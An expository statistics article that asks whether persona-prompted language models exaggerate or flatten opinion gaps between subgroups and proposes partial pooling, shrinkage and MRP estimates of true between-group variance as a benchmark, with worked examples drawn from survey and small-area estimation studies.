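# Shrinkage as a benchmark for simulated group opinion: do persona-prompted language models amplify subgroup differences?

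## Group opinions, persona prompts and the question of amplification

Opinion surveys usually report what the public thinks overall and how groups within it differ. A gap is the difference between two groups' average answers to one question. If a survey asks people to rate the harm of a false rumour from 1 to 6, and women average 4.2 while men average 3.9, the gender gap (women's average minus men's) is 0.3 points. With a gap that small, the two groups' answers overlap a great deal, and many men would rate the rumour as more harmful than the average woman does.

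Since about 2022, researchers and companies have also produced group averages without surveying anyone. In persona prompting, they tell a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, to answer as a person with stated attributes, such as a woman or a man, and treat the output as survey data. A model that answers survey questions this way is a simulated respondent. Some studies have found the gaps between simulated groups too wide, and others too narrow. Both findings depend on an estimate of the real gap, which small surveys measure poorly because chance alone produces differences between groups. Survey statisticians address this problem with partial pooling, which pulls noisy group estimates toward a common value. Partial pooling might also provide a standard for judging simulated groups.

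### Where persona prompting came from

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, set out the method that much later work follows. They created one simulated counterpart for each real participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters. To do this, they turned the participant's recorded attributes into a short first-person backstory (I am a strong Republican, I am white, I am male) and had GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, complete a sentence about how this person had voted. People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the electorate, so a model trained on their text will not produce a representative public by itself. With the mix of people taken from the survey, the model only has to produce the answer that goes with each profile.

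Simulated vote shares were fairly close to those of the human respondents. Support for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 39.1% in the simulation, against 40.4% among humans. For Donald Trump it was 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020. Argyle and colleagues called the underlying property "algorithmic fidelity", meaning that the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model's output mirror those in human subgroups. They argued that a model has many biases, and that the right backstory selects the one that belongs to a given group.

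That result concerns a model now several generations old and is not a measure of the gaps between groups. In the 2020 data, the simulated vote matched the reported vote for 88% of men and 90% of women. These rates would still allow an error of up to 22 percentage points in the gender gap, if all the mismatches among men ran in one direction and all those among women ran in the other. Nothing suggests that the errors were so lopsided, but agreement person by person does not determine the size of a group difference, and agreement on the overall average constrains it even less. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, give the example of two equally large groups in which 30% and 70% of people hold some view. A model that returns 50% for both groups matches the overall average exactly but misses the 40-point gap.

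The backstories also listed up to ten attributes, including party and ideology, so a simulated man and a simulated woman usually differed in more than gender. Many later experiments state only one attribute, so any systematic difference between the answers "as a woman" and "as a man" comes from that single word.

### Why people use it

The plainest reason to simulate respondents is cost. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, recruits its panel by posting letters to randomly selected home addresses and lets people answer by web or phone, which takes time and labour. Simmons and Hare (2023) point out in *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* that response rates to telephone surveys routinely fall below 10%, even in the most careful studies. By contrast, one of the three studies by Argyle and colleagues cost $29 in model fees. They recommended simulated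 respondents chiefly for use before a human survey, to try out question wordings, drop weak measures and decide what to analyse.

Simulated respondents are now used well beyond pilot work. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, call their use common practice in computational social science. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, say that simulated answers now inform product, policy and market decisions.

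Even a large survey has few respondents in each group once an analyst divides the sample by sex, age, region and religion together. In 1960 the Simulmatics Corporation sorted the American electorate into 480 voter types for John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign, which Simmons and Hare describe as an ancestor of today's simulations. A single poll of 1,000 people would average about two respondents per type, so Simulmatics pooled many polls. A language model can generate answers for any of the 480 types, as often as the user likes.

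Unfortunately, the simulations do worst on small and hard-to-reach groups. Taday Morocho and colleagues found that adding a persona changed most answers very little, but that the distortion fell disproportionately on underrepresented subgroups. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew study (Smith 2026), reports especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. More simulated answers do not help. Suppose that 45% of a human group agrees with a statement and the model agrees 50% of the time. Hou and Wang calculate that a nominal 95% confidence interval built from 100 simulated answers contains the human figure 81% of the time. With 1,000 answers it does so 11% of the time, because the interval narrows around the model's 50%.

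### Choosing which claims to check

The main case here comes from fact-checking. Far more doubtful claims circulate online than professional fact-checkers can examine, so someone has to decide which ones to check. *Diverse, but Divisive* (Neumann, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes this step, claim prioritization, as weighing how likely a claim is to spread, how believable it is, whether it exploits a vulnerable audience, and how much harm it could do. Software already helps with the selection.

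A false rumour seldom harms all groups equally. One about abortion law affects women more directly than men, and one about immigration raids matters most to immigrants. Fact-checkers who choose claims by reader demand tend to miss these differences. Until 2023, for example, Snopes described its policy as writing about whatever the greatest number of readers asked about, which can overlook harm to minorities. The alternative is to find out how different groups see the harm in a claim. Surveying a panel of women and men about every new claim would be slow and expensive, but a language model can answer in seconds. The user tells the model to answer as if it were a woman, and then separately as a man, and each time asks it to rate from 1 to 6 how likely the claim is to harm some demographic groups more than others. Neumann and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time,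 and found that it exaggerated the gender differences they had measured in people.

Exaggerated gaps could mislead organisations that serve a particular public, as the broadcaster Univision serves Spanish speakers in the United States. Such an organisation would reasonably ask which issues matter more to that public than to others. If the simulated gaps are too wide, staff spend time checking claims that concern the group hardly more than anyone else, while false claims that do affect its members go unchecked. But if a model doubled every gap, the ranking of claims by gap would stay the same, and an organisation that worked down the list from the top would choose the same claims. Exaggeration does harm when it is uneven across topics, when the organisation applies a cut-off (such as checking any claim on which women and men differ by a full point), or when someone publishes the gap itself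 as a finding about women and men.

Gaps that are too narrow do less visible harm. A claim that alarms one group appears to be of moderate concern to everyone, so it drops down the list. For a small minority, the result is close to the old Snopes rule, because an average over the whole public mostly reflects the majority. Neumann and colleagues also argue that a selection process is unfair to a group if it discounts what that group thinks is urgent, whatever it ends up selecting.

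### Amplification, flattening and compression

Amplification means that simulated differences between groups are larger than the true human differences, and flattening means that they are smaller. If the true gap is 0.3 points, simulated averages of 4.7 for women and 3.5 for men amplify it to 1.2 points, while averages of 4.1 and 4.0 flatten it to 0.1. A simulated gap can also be reversed, with men more worried than women when women are actually more worried. A measure based only on the gap's absolute size cannot detect reversal.

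Recent studies have found that models can exaggerate, flatten or even reverse differences between groups. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), another part of the Pew study, found that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found nearly the opposite in two US surveys. The models kept group differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found that whether models exaggerate or flatten group differences depends on the topic. These studies differ in their questions, groups and amount of prompt detail, so they need not contradict each other, but they do show that simulated groups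 don't always differ too much.

Compression is a separate effect, in which simulated answers vary less within a group than human answers do. A hundred women asked about the rumour will use most of the scale from 1 to 6, but a model that answers a hundred times as a woman may return 5 nearly every time. Researchers could treat disagreement between respondents as error in many labelling tasks, but *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that in a survey the variation is usually what they want to study.

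The total variation in a set of answers is the sum of the variation within groups and the variation between group averages. A model can get one of these wrong without the other, or get both wrong in opposite directions. The simulated respondents in the Pew study exaggerated subgroup differences and also made some answers look nearly universal. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, from the polling company Verasight, describes a similar case. On a question about relaxing local zoning rules to build more homes, the model overstated support for both positions and gave almost no "don't know" answers.

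Reduced variety within groups is easy to confuse with exaggerated differences between them, for two reasons. First, researchers often express a gap as a fraction of the spread of individual answers. If human answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a gap of 0.3 is a fifth of a standard deviation. If a model reproduces that gap exactly but its answers have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the gap becomes three fifths of a standard deviation and looks amplified, although only the spread has changed. Second, on yes-or-no questions, a group's average determines its variety. If 60% of women agree with a statement but 95% of simulated women do, the simulated women disagree with one another much less than real women do. A model that pushes one group toward unanimity will therefore often widen the gap between groups as well.

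### Why partial pooling suggests a standard

All these definitions refer to the true human gap, which nobody observes directly. Suppose women and men do not differ at all in how harmful they think a rumour is, and a researcher asks 20 of each. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the two averages will still typically differ by about 0.4 points, more than the real gap in the opening example. With 1,000 of each, the typical difference falls to about 0.05. Small samples therefore make groups look further apart than they are, and the largest gaps in a table of small groups are often the least trustworthy.

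Partial pooling builds this suspicion into the estimate by combining each group's own data with data from all the groups, and giving the group's own data less weight when they are noisier. The estimate for a group with thousands of respondents stays close to their average answer, while the estimate for a group with a dozen moves most of the way toward the common value, or toward what a statistical model predicts for people like them. This movement is called shrinkage. The version most familiar to political scientists is multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which makes such estimates for many narrow types of person and then averages them, weighting each type by its share of the population. Simmons and Hare describe MRP as the state of the art for estimating subgroup opinion, and propose language models as a possible alternative or complement to it.

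Shrinkage matters for simulated gaps in two ways. First, it corrects the human gaps that a model is compared with. Sampling noise tends to widen the raw gaps in a small survey, so a model that matches their width amplifies the true gaps. Second, it limits how far a prediction should move from the overall average. Someone who knows only that a stranger is a woman should predict an answer close to that average, and move further from it only on questions where there is good evidence that women and men disagree. The same rule can apply to a persona-prompted model.

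The analogy is loose because a simulated gap is not an estimate from a small sample of people. Running the model ten thousand more times would not bring the gap closer to the human one, so there is no sampling noise for shrinkage to remove. If simulated gaps are too wide, the cause is how the model turns the word "woman" or "man" into an answer.

Counting how often a model's figure exceeds the human one is also not enough, because a fact-checker who sets a cut-off needs to know the size of the excess. Hou and Wang made such a count for the effects of experimental treatments, which are differences between conditions, not between demographic groups. In one archive of text-based survey experiments, the estimates of GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, were larger in absolute value than the human estimates 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and the typical excess was 0.66 percentage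 points. In an archive of psychology and management experiments, they were larger 68.4% of the time.

We can therefore measure amplification by comparing two sets of gaps over many survey questions. The first is the true gaps between women and men, estimated by removing sampling noise, and the second is the gaps between a model's answers as a woman and as a man. If we divide the size of the model's gaps by the size of the true gaps, a ratio above one means amplification and a ratio below one means flattening. We can also test whether the partially pooled estimate or the simulated one is closer to the truth where human data are scarce.

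## How partial pooling estimates subgroup opinion

How far an estimate should shrink depends on how much the groups truly differ and how much sample averages vary by chance. Morris (1983) describes the standard model in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, with one variance for each source of variation. Each group has a true average θ, and these true averages are normally distributed around a common value μ with variance A. A survey yields a sample average y, which is normally distributed around θ with sampling variance V. The analyst treats V as known because it follows from the number of respondents and the spread of their answers.

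### The pooling weight

To estimate θ, partial pooling puts weight w on the group's sample average and the rest on the common value:

estimate = w × y + (1 − w) × μ

The expected squared error of this estimate has two parts. Sampling error contributes w²V, and the group's real distance from the common value contributes (1 − w)²A. Their sum is smallest when wV = (1 − w)A, which gives the pooling weight:

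w = A / (A + V)

Morris writes the same rule using a "shrinking coefficient" B = V / (V + A), which equals 1 − w. If the groups do not differ, A is zero and every group gets the common value, however large its sample.

Suppose 50% of the public supports a policy, true support varies between groups with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and 64% of respondents in one group support it. A is then 25, in squared percentage points. For a yes-or-no question with support near 50%, V is about 2,500 divided by the number of respondents in the group.

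| Respondents in the group | V | Pooling weight | Pooled estimate | Typical error, raw | Typical error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.33 | 54.7% | 7.1 points | 4.1 points |
| 200 | 12.5 | 0.67 | 59.3% | 3.5 points | 2.9 points |
| 800 | 3.1 | 0.89 | 62.4% | 1.8 points | 1.7 points |

With 50 respondents, the estimate keeps only a third of the group's 14-point lead over the public, because most of that lead is probably luck. A sample of 50 misses the truth by 7 points or more about a third of the time, whereas a group whose true support was 64% would be 2.8 standard deviations from the common value. With 800 respondents, luck can explain little of the lead, so the estimate stays close to the sample's figure.

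The typical errors in the table are averages over many groups, and shrinkage can make the estimate for a particular group worse. If true support in this group is 64%, pooled estimates from repeated samples of 50 people would average 54.7%, more than nine points too low.

In practice the analyst also has to estimate μ and A. Sample averages vary both because groups differ and because of chance, so when all groups have the same V, the variance of the sample averages is about A + V. Subtracting V gives an estimate of A, which is set to zero if negative. For example, if many groups of 50 respondents each have V = 50 and their sample averages have a variance of 75, A is about 25. The method in Morris needs at least four groups to estimate a single common value, and more to estimate a regression, so two groups, such as women and men, are too few.

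### From batting averages to incomes

The mathematical case for shrinkage began with the statistician Charles Stein. He showed that, for estimating several unrelated averages, there is a rule with a smaller total squared error than using each group's own sample average, whatever the true averages are. In 1961 Willard James and Stein published a simple rule of this kind for three or more averages. It pulls all the sample averages toward a chosen point, and pulls harder when they lie close to it. The proof does not require the true averages to come from a common distribution, so the rule reduces the error even when the groups differ, although the gain is largest when they are alike.

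In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) set out to show that the gain from shrinkage was large enough to matter in practice. They took 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and predicted each player's batting average (the share of official at bats that produce a hit) for the rest of the season. The pooling weight was 0.21, so the predictions were close together. On the scale they used, total squared error fell from 17.56 with the raw averages to 5.01 with the shrunken ones, and shrinkage improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players. Efron and Morris later explained the result to general readers in the Scientific American article *Stein's Paradox in Statistics*.

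One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was an unusually good hitter. Shrinkage cut his prediction from .400, his average at the time, to .290. He hit .346 over the rest of the season, so the shrunken figure missed by slightly more than the raw one. Stein's guarantee applies only to the total error. For a single average, shrinkage can multiply the expected squared error by as much as a quarter of the number of averages, which is about 4.5 here. Efron and Morris therefore also tried a version that limits how far any one estimate can move. It gave Clemente .351 but made the total error somewhat larger. In opinion research, a group already known to be unusual would raise the same problem.

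When sample sizes differ, partial pooling can also change the order of the groups. Efron and Morris estimated the prevalence of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The highest observed rate was 29% above what the city's age structure would predict, with a standard error of 30 points. Shrinkage reduced the excess to 3.5%, which put the city behind others with lower but more precisely measured rates. The second-highest rate, 21% above prediction with a standard error of 4 points, fell only to 19% and became the highest. If a fact-checking organisation ranks rumours by gender gap using surveys of different sizes, partial pooling could change its ranking in the same way.

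Each group can shrink toward its own predicted value instead of one common value. In work for the US Census Bureau published in 1979, Fay and Herriot estimated income per head for thousands of small places where the 1970 census had asked only a sample of residents about income. As Morris describes it, they predicted each place's income from its housing values and tax data, then combined that prediction with the sample average. The formula for the pooling weight stays the same, but A is now the variance that remains after the prediction.

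The target of shrinkage can matter more than the amount. For the earlier group with 50 respondents and 64% support, a regression on members' age and education might predict 60%, and the errors of such predictions might have a standard deviation of only 2 points. The pooling weight would then fall to 0.07, yet the estimate would rise from 54.7% to 60.3%. If the regression includes sex, the estimate for a group of women shrinks toward the regression's prediction for women, so the difference between the sexes can remain even under very strong shrinkage.

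### The two steps of MRP

MRP extends this idea to narrow types of person. *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression* (Gelman and Little, 1997) combined the regression models of small-area estimation (methods for places or groups with few respondents) with the kind of population counts that survey researchers use for weighting. Classical weighting becomes unstable when cells, which are combinations of state and demographic categories, hold few respondents, but the combined model could handle many more cells. *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification* (Park, Gelman and Bafumi, 2004) applied the approach to polls from the 1988 and 1992 US presidential elections and compared its state estimates with the election results.

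The first step fits one regression to all respondents. *Improving Subnational Opinion Estimation from Cluster-Sampled Polls* (Auslen, 2024) gives a typical version for a 1980s Gallup poll. The log-odds that a person supports a policy equal a baseline plus adjustments for race, sex, age group, education and state. Using log-odds keeps every probability between 0 and 1. The adjustments for the four age groups come from a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance estimated by the regression, so the adjustment for an age group with few respondents shrinks toward zero. A state's adjustment shrinks toward a prediction based on the state's region, Republican vote share and share of evangelical Christians and Mormons, much as in Fay and Herriot's method.

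With three racial categories, two sexes, four age groups, four levels of education and 50 states, this regression covers 4,800 types of person. A poll of 1,600 people has one respondent for every three types, so most types have no respondents. The regression predicts the opinion of those types from the adjustments alone.

The second step, poststratification, averages these predictions using the number of people of each type in the population. Pitts, Yomogida and colleagues, in *Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Using Margins of Poststratifiers*, write the estimate for any subgroup as

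subgroup estimate = Σ (N × prediction) / Σ N

where N is the number of people in a cell and the sums run over the cells that belong to the subgroup. For women, they run over every cell of women.

Poststratification corrects the sample's mix of people without changing the predictions for each cell. Suppose 60% of women with a degree and 40% of women without one support a policy, and 70% of the women in the sample have a degree, compared with 40% of women in the population. The sample mix gives 54% support among women, and the population mix gives 48%. This step involves no shrinkage, and it can widen or narrow a gender gap depending on how the sample of each sex differs from the population. It also cannot correct bias within a cell. If women who answer surveys worry more about misinformation than women of the same age, race, education and state who refuse, the estimate of women's concern will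 be too high however the analyst weights the cells.

It also requires counts for every combination of characteristics, which analysts often lack. Pitts and colleagues had only separate totals for each characteristic of people with HIV in New York City, so they had to model the cell sizes as well as the outcomes. US political researchers sometimes have records of individual voters. Ghitza and Gelman (2020), in *Voter Registration Databases and MRP*, fitted a regression to 17,424 survey respondents and applied it to a file of 191 million registered voters.

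### How MRP treats sex

Whether MRP shrinks a gender gap depends on how the regression models sex. An analyst can give sex an ordinary coefficient, a single number that the regression adds for women and estimates without shrinkage. Or the analyst can treat women and men like the age groups, giving each an adjustment drawn from a common distribution, which shrinks both adjustments toward zero.

Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, list seven earlier applications, starting with Park and colleagues. All seven include sex, but the list doesn't show whether it gets a pooled adjustment or an ordinary coefficient. The 1988 election poll data that Gelman and Jennifer Hill prepared for their textbook on multilevel models suggest an ordinary coefficient. The version in *election 88*, an example for the statistical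 software package greta, includes the number of categories for age, education, state and region, which a program needs in order to pool them, but not for "female" or "black". Pitts and colleagues, who include Gelman, state explicitly that variables with two categories get ordinary coefficients with flat priors, which do not pull them toward zero, and that only variables with more categories get pooled adjustments.

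Practice varies. Auslen's equation partially pools the two sexes and gives them their own variance, and Buttice and Highton's general equation treats all demographic characteristics this way.

When gender has an ordinary coefficient with a flat prior, MRP hardly shrinks the national gender gap, so its estimate of the gap is not necessarily cautious. MRP adjusts the gap for differences in age, race and education, then adds back the differences that exist in the population. It removes little of the sampling noise. In a poll of 750 women and 750 men with support near 50%, that noise gives the gap a standard error of about 2.6 points.

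In a poll of that size, with 750 respondents of each sex and the 5-point standard deviation from the earlier example, the pooling weight is 0.88, so pooling would narrow the gap between men and women by only about an eighth. That standard deviation is also a guess, because a single poll contains almost no information about it. The guide to Stan's *multilevel regression and poststratification* notes, for another statistical program, that if the adjustments have to sum to zero, the one for men is the negative of the one for women. The analyst then has only one number from which to estimate the standard deviation, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of prior.

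In a state with eight women and seven men in the sample, the raw gender gap has a standard error of about 26 points. A regression with no interaction between gender and state applies the national gap, in log-odds, to every state, regardless of the state's raw gap. The worked model in marginaleffects' *Mixed effects regression and post stratification*, which estimates opinion on cutting police budgets, includes an ordinary coefficient for gender and an additional gender effect that varies by state. This keeps the national gap close to the data and shrinks each state's gap toward the national one. The same approach could shrink a national gender gap by pooling it with other gaps, such as those on other questions in the same survey.

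### When MRP works

Almost all the evidence on MRP's accuracy concerns states. Election officials count votes by state, so Park and colleagues could compare their estimates with the results. Votes aren't counted by sex, and researchers usually have only weaker ways to check estimates for demographic subgroups. Ghitza and Gelman, for example, found that their estimates were stable, plausible and close to exit polls, which are also surveys.

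Buttice and Highton carried out the broadest test of MRP's state estimates at the time. Earlier studies using samples the size of a normal national poll had covered two and six issues. Buttice and Highton used 89 policy questions from large academic surveys, each put to at least 25,000 people, and treated everyone who answered a question as its population. For each question, they drew 200 random samples of 1,500 people, ran MRP on every sample, and compared the estimates with the full survey's state averages.

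Accuracy varied widely by question. The average correlation between estimated and "true" state opinion ranged from 0.09 for the worst question to 0.91 for the best, with a median of 0.56, and it was below 0.5 for 33 of the 89 questions. On nearly half the questions, the typical error for a state was at least three quarters of the standard deviation of true opinion across states. The method did best on 13 questions about abortion, gay rights and stem cell research, where the correlation averaged 0.81, against 0.51 for the rest. Earlier studies had drawn heavily on such issues, which helps explain their optimistic conclusions.

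Most of this variation depended on how much states differed relative to the disagreement within them, and on how well the state-level predictors (here presidential vote and the share of religious conservatives) tracked those differences. The predictors matter because half the states have fewer than 20 expected respondents in a sample of 1,500, so partial pooling gives their own data little weight and relies mostly on the prediction. How well individual characteristics such as age and sex predicted opinion made little difference to the accuracy of state estimates.

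Because the two conditions tend to occur together in real surveys, Buttice and Highton also simulated populations in which they could vary each one separately, using low and high values from the range across the 89 questions. The average correlations with true state opinion were:

| | Weak state predictors | Strong state predictors |
|---|---|---|
| States differ little | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| States differ a lot | 0.61 | 0.87 |

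A larger sample helps only if it is much larger. On the real questions, samples of 3,000 barely improved the estimates, while samples of 10,000 raised the average correlation from 0.58 to 0.75. Buttice and Highton did not recommend returning to raw state averages, which tended to do even worse where MRP did badly. They worried that a researcher with one ordinary poll cannot measure either condition, and so cannot tell a good set of estimates from a bad one.

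Some of the poor performance came from the test itself. In *Mister P*, a reply on Gelman's blog, Lax, Phillips and Ghitza (2013) objected that the "true" state averages were noisy. Buttice and Highton mention a survey of 30,000 people with only 95 respondents from Vermont, whose average would have a standard error of about 5 points. Lax and Phillips put the reliability of these averages at about 0.8 and guessed that the real correlations were about a third higher than reported. That guess looks too high, since the usual correction for a reliability of 0.8 raises a correlation by only about 12%, although some questions were far less reliable than the average. Ghitza reran the analysis with MRP estimates from the full surveys as the truth and census data for the population counts, and got correlations about 40% higher. The estimates he treated as the truth share assumptions with the estimates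 he tested, which may have raised the correlations, but he still found that results varied by question. Lax and Phillips expected a typical error of about 2.7 points per state if researchers choose a good state-level predictor. Buttice and Highton (2013) responded that they still considered performance highly variable and that one sample gives little indication of how good its estimates are.

Auslen's later evaluation shows that MRP can fail because of how the pollster chose respondents. In September 1980 Gallup interviewed 1,602 people at home about a ban on abortion, in a limited number of randomly chosen localities. Standard MRP estimated that Utah, one of the most religious and conservative states, was the state most opposed to a ban, and its state estimates barely correlated with a measure of abortion opinion built from surveys between 1974 and 1998. The poll had five respondents in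 Utah, apparently all from one city, and the two who answered the question both opposed a ban. Auslen argues that MRP attributed the opinion of one locality to the whole state. Two answers alone should not move a pooled estimate far, so the regression on state vote and religion probably went wrong as well, because it was fitted to similarly patchy samples in other states.

Neighbours resemble one another, so ten respondents from one locality carry less information about a state than ten from all over it. A formula for V that treats these respondents as independent makes V too small and the weight on the group's own data too large. Auslen's remedy adds the type of community to the regression, so that a small city in Utah also shares information with small cities in other states. This reduced the average error of state estimates by 2.1% to 3.3% compared with standard MRP. Pooling several polls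 also helped, but only when they added new localities.

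## What spread of subgroup opinion the theory leads one to expect

To judge whether simulated groups are too far apart, a researcher needs a measure of how far apart real groups are. A survey supplies two obvious measures, the spread of its raw group averages and the spread of its partially pooled estimates. The raw spread is wider than the true spread and the pooled spread is narrower, so the same simulation can seem to flatten group differences when compared with the raw spread and to amplify them when compared with the pooled spread.

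### Raw, true and pooled spread

Suppose again that the groups' true averages have variance A around a common value, and that a survey adds sampling variance V to each. The sampling errors are unrelated to the true averages, so the variances add:

raw variance = A + V

Partial pooling multiplies each group's distance from the common value by the pooling weight w, which is A / (A + V). Multiplying distances by w multiplies their variance by w squared:

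pooled variance = w² × (A + V) = w × A

In the earlier example, true support for a policy varied between groups with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each group had 50 respondents. A is then 25 and V is 50. The raw spread is the square root of 75, or 8.7 points. The pooling weight is a third, so the pooled spread is the square root of 8.3, or 2.9 points.

A language model that reproduced every group's true average exactly would have a spread of 5 points. The last two columns of the table show that spread divided by each of the survey's figures.

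| Respondents per group | Raw spread | True spread | Pooled spread | Perfect model ÷ raw | Perfect model ÷ pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.7 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| 200 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| 800 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.94 | 1.06 |

With 50 respondents per group, this perfect model would appear to flatten group differences by 42% when compared with the raw averages, but to amplify them by 73% when compared with the pooled estimates from the same survey.

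Judkins and Liu (2000), in *Correcting the Bias in the Range of a Statistic Across Small Areas*, derived the same two errors for US states. They measured differences between states as the share of all variation between individuals that lies between states. With a share of 1%, as in the example above, and 50 respondents per state, they calculated that the raw variance is 198% too high. Some real shares are even smaller, such as 0.8% for the percentage of people in work in 1994 and 0.3% for the unemployment rate in 1993. They concluded that raw averages give a reasonable picture of the spread between states only with several thousand interviews in each state.

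The pooled spread is too narrow because a pooled estimate includes only the differences that the survey could detect. In the example, the variance of the pooled estimates (8.3) and the remaining uncertainty about each group (a variance of 16.7) add up to the true variance of 25. Jaffe, Ignatiadis and Sen (2025), in *Constrained Denoising, Empirical Bayes, and Optimal Transport*, show that the variances add up this way for the best squared-error estimate under any distribution of true values, not just the normal one. They trace the mistake of ignoring the missing variance back to astronomy, where Arthur Eddington complained in 1940 that astronomers were treating the distribution of their corrected measurements as the distribution of the true values. He wrote that the corrected values had too little spread by as much as the uncorrected ones had too much. In the example, this is exactly right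 for ratios of standard deviations, since 8.7 / 5 and 5 / 2.9 both equal 1.73 before rounding.

The spread of pooled estimates is not a suitable standard for simulated groups because it depends on how many people the survey interviewed, which has no bearing on how a language model should answer. Partial pooling does, however, supply an estimate of A, the true variance between groups. Analysts compute A to produce the pooled estimates but often do not report it.

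Shrinkage removes less of the spread when the predictors are good. The earlier regression on age and education has errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. Shrinkage affects only those errors, so the final estimates have a spread of about 4.6 points, close to the true 5. MRP estimates can therefore have nearly the right spread or far too little, depending on how good their predictors are.

### Best guesses and faithful sets of groups

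Judkins and Liu credit Thomas Louis with noticing in 1984 that pooled estimates compress the variation between groups too much. Louis proposed a compromise that statisticians now call a constrained Bayes estimate. In the simplest case, it multiplies each group's distance from the common value by the square root of w instead of w, which makes the variance of the estimates equal to A. A group of 50 in which 64% support the policy gets an estimate of 58.1%, compared with 54.7% under ordinary partial pooling.

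The constraint makes the estimates for individual groups somewhat less accurate. The typical error rises from 4.1 to 4.6 points, still well below the 7.1 points of the raw averages. Jaffe and colleagues prove that the constraint can at most double the expected squared error, so the typical error grows by at most about 41%.

Judkins and Liu applied the method to the Current Population Survey, the source of official US unemployment figures. Between 1978 and 1981, more experienced interviewers went back to some households to check the first answers. Across states, the error in the unemployment rate seemed to range from 32.3% too low in Washington, DC, to 8.6% too high in New Mexico. This 41-point range was alarming because the federal government was using the survey to distribute funds for training and other services for unemployed people. Ordinary partial pooling cut the range to 15 points,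 and the constrained estimates put it at 21. Judkins and Liu still found a 21-point range disturbing, but much less so than the original 41.

*Constrained Bayes Estimation With Applications* (Ghosh, 1992) extended the approach to a wide class of models, motivated by subgroup analyses that need to identify which groups lie above or below a cut-off. Among 1,000 groups from the running example, about 23 truly lie more than 10 points above the common value. The raw averages of 50 respondents would put about 124 groups above that line, and the pooled estimates would usually put none there. Constrained estimates would put about the right number there, but many would be the wrong groups, because matching the spread adds no information about any particular group.

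Pooled estimates can also hide differences in direction. Jaffe and colleagues reanalysed a marketing experiment that measured how much a promotional email changed the odds that customers in different segments visited a website. The pooled estimates were positive for almost every segment, but a separate estimate of the distribution of true effects indicated that a sizable fraction were negative. Similarly, a table of pooled gender gaps might show women slightly more worried than men about every rumour, even if men were more worried about many of them.

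A reader might also want to know the order of the groups. Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple-goal estimates in two-stage hierarchical models*, showed that no single set of estimates can be best for the individual values, the ranks and the overall distribution, and proposed a set that does well on all three. Lee (2026), in *The Geometry of Informativeness*, describes the method. The analyst estimates the distribution of true values, orders the groups by expected rank, and assigns values from that distribution in the same order, with the highest value going to the highest-ranked group. Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues (2006), in *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models*, argue that a single set is easier to communicate and more credible than a separate set for each purpose.

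Unequal sample sizes make all this harder. In *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, Gelman and Price (1999) simulated cancer death rates with no geographical pattern for some 3,000 US counties, which had an average of 80,000 people, and worked out which counties a map of the highest tenth would highlight. On a map of raw rates, the highlighted counties would average 16,000 people, because a few chance deaths make the rate in a small county very high. On a map of pooled rates, they would average 190,000, because partial pooling pulls the estimates for small counties toward the overall mean, whatever their true rates.

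Small religious or ethnic groups in an opinion survey are like the small counties. Their raw averages tend to be extreme, and pooling tends to pull them close to the overall average. Even a perfect simulation would therefore seem to understate differences most for these groups when researchers compare it with raw data, and to exaggerate differences most for them when researchers compare it with pooled estimates. This could explain some of the errors that researchers report for simulated minorities.

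Gelman and Price's remedy is to draw several complete sets of plausible values. For the group of 50 with 64% support, each draw would come from a normal distribution with a mean of 54.7% and a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Each set then has the right spread on average, and the differences between sets show how much remains uncertain. Gelman and Price thought this useful for exploring data but likely to confuse most audiences, and they knew of no satisfactory way to produce a single map for general use.

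The right target therefore depends on the purpose. The pooled estimate is the best guess for a single group, but estimating how polarised the groups are, or how many exceed a cut-off, requires a set of values with the true spread. Whether persona prompting exaggerates group differences is a question about spread, so the simulated spread should be compared with A.

### Why two groups are not enough

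Estimating A requires several groups, and a comparison of women and men has only two. Two is also too few for Stein's guarantee, which requires at least three averages, or four if the analyst also estimates the common value. Stigler (1990) explains this geometrically by plotting each group's true average against its sample average. Raw estimates lie on the 45-degree line, where the two are equal, but the line that best predicts true averages from sample averages is usually flatter, because extreme sample averages are partly due to luck. Shrinkage approximates this flatter line. With two groups, the best-fitting line always runs exactly through both points, so there is no flatter line to approximate and no guaranteed gain.

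Suppose that in the earlier poll of 750 women and 750 men, 52% of the women and 48% of the men support a policy. The poll measures this 4-point gap fairly well. But how far to shrink the gap depends on the standard deviation between the sexes, and a conventional 95% interval for that standard deviation would run from zero to about 90 percentage points.

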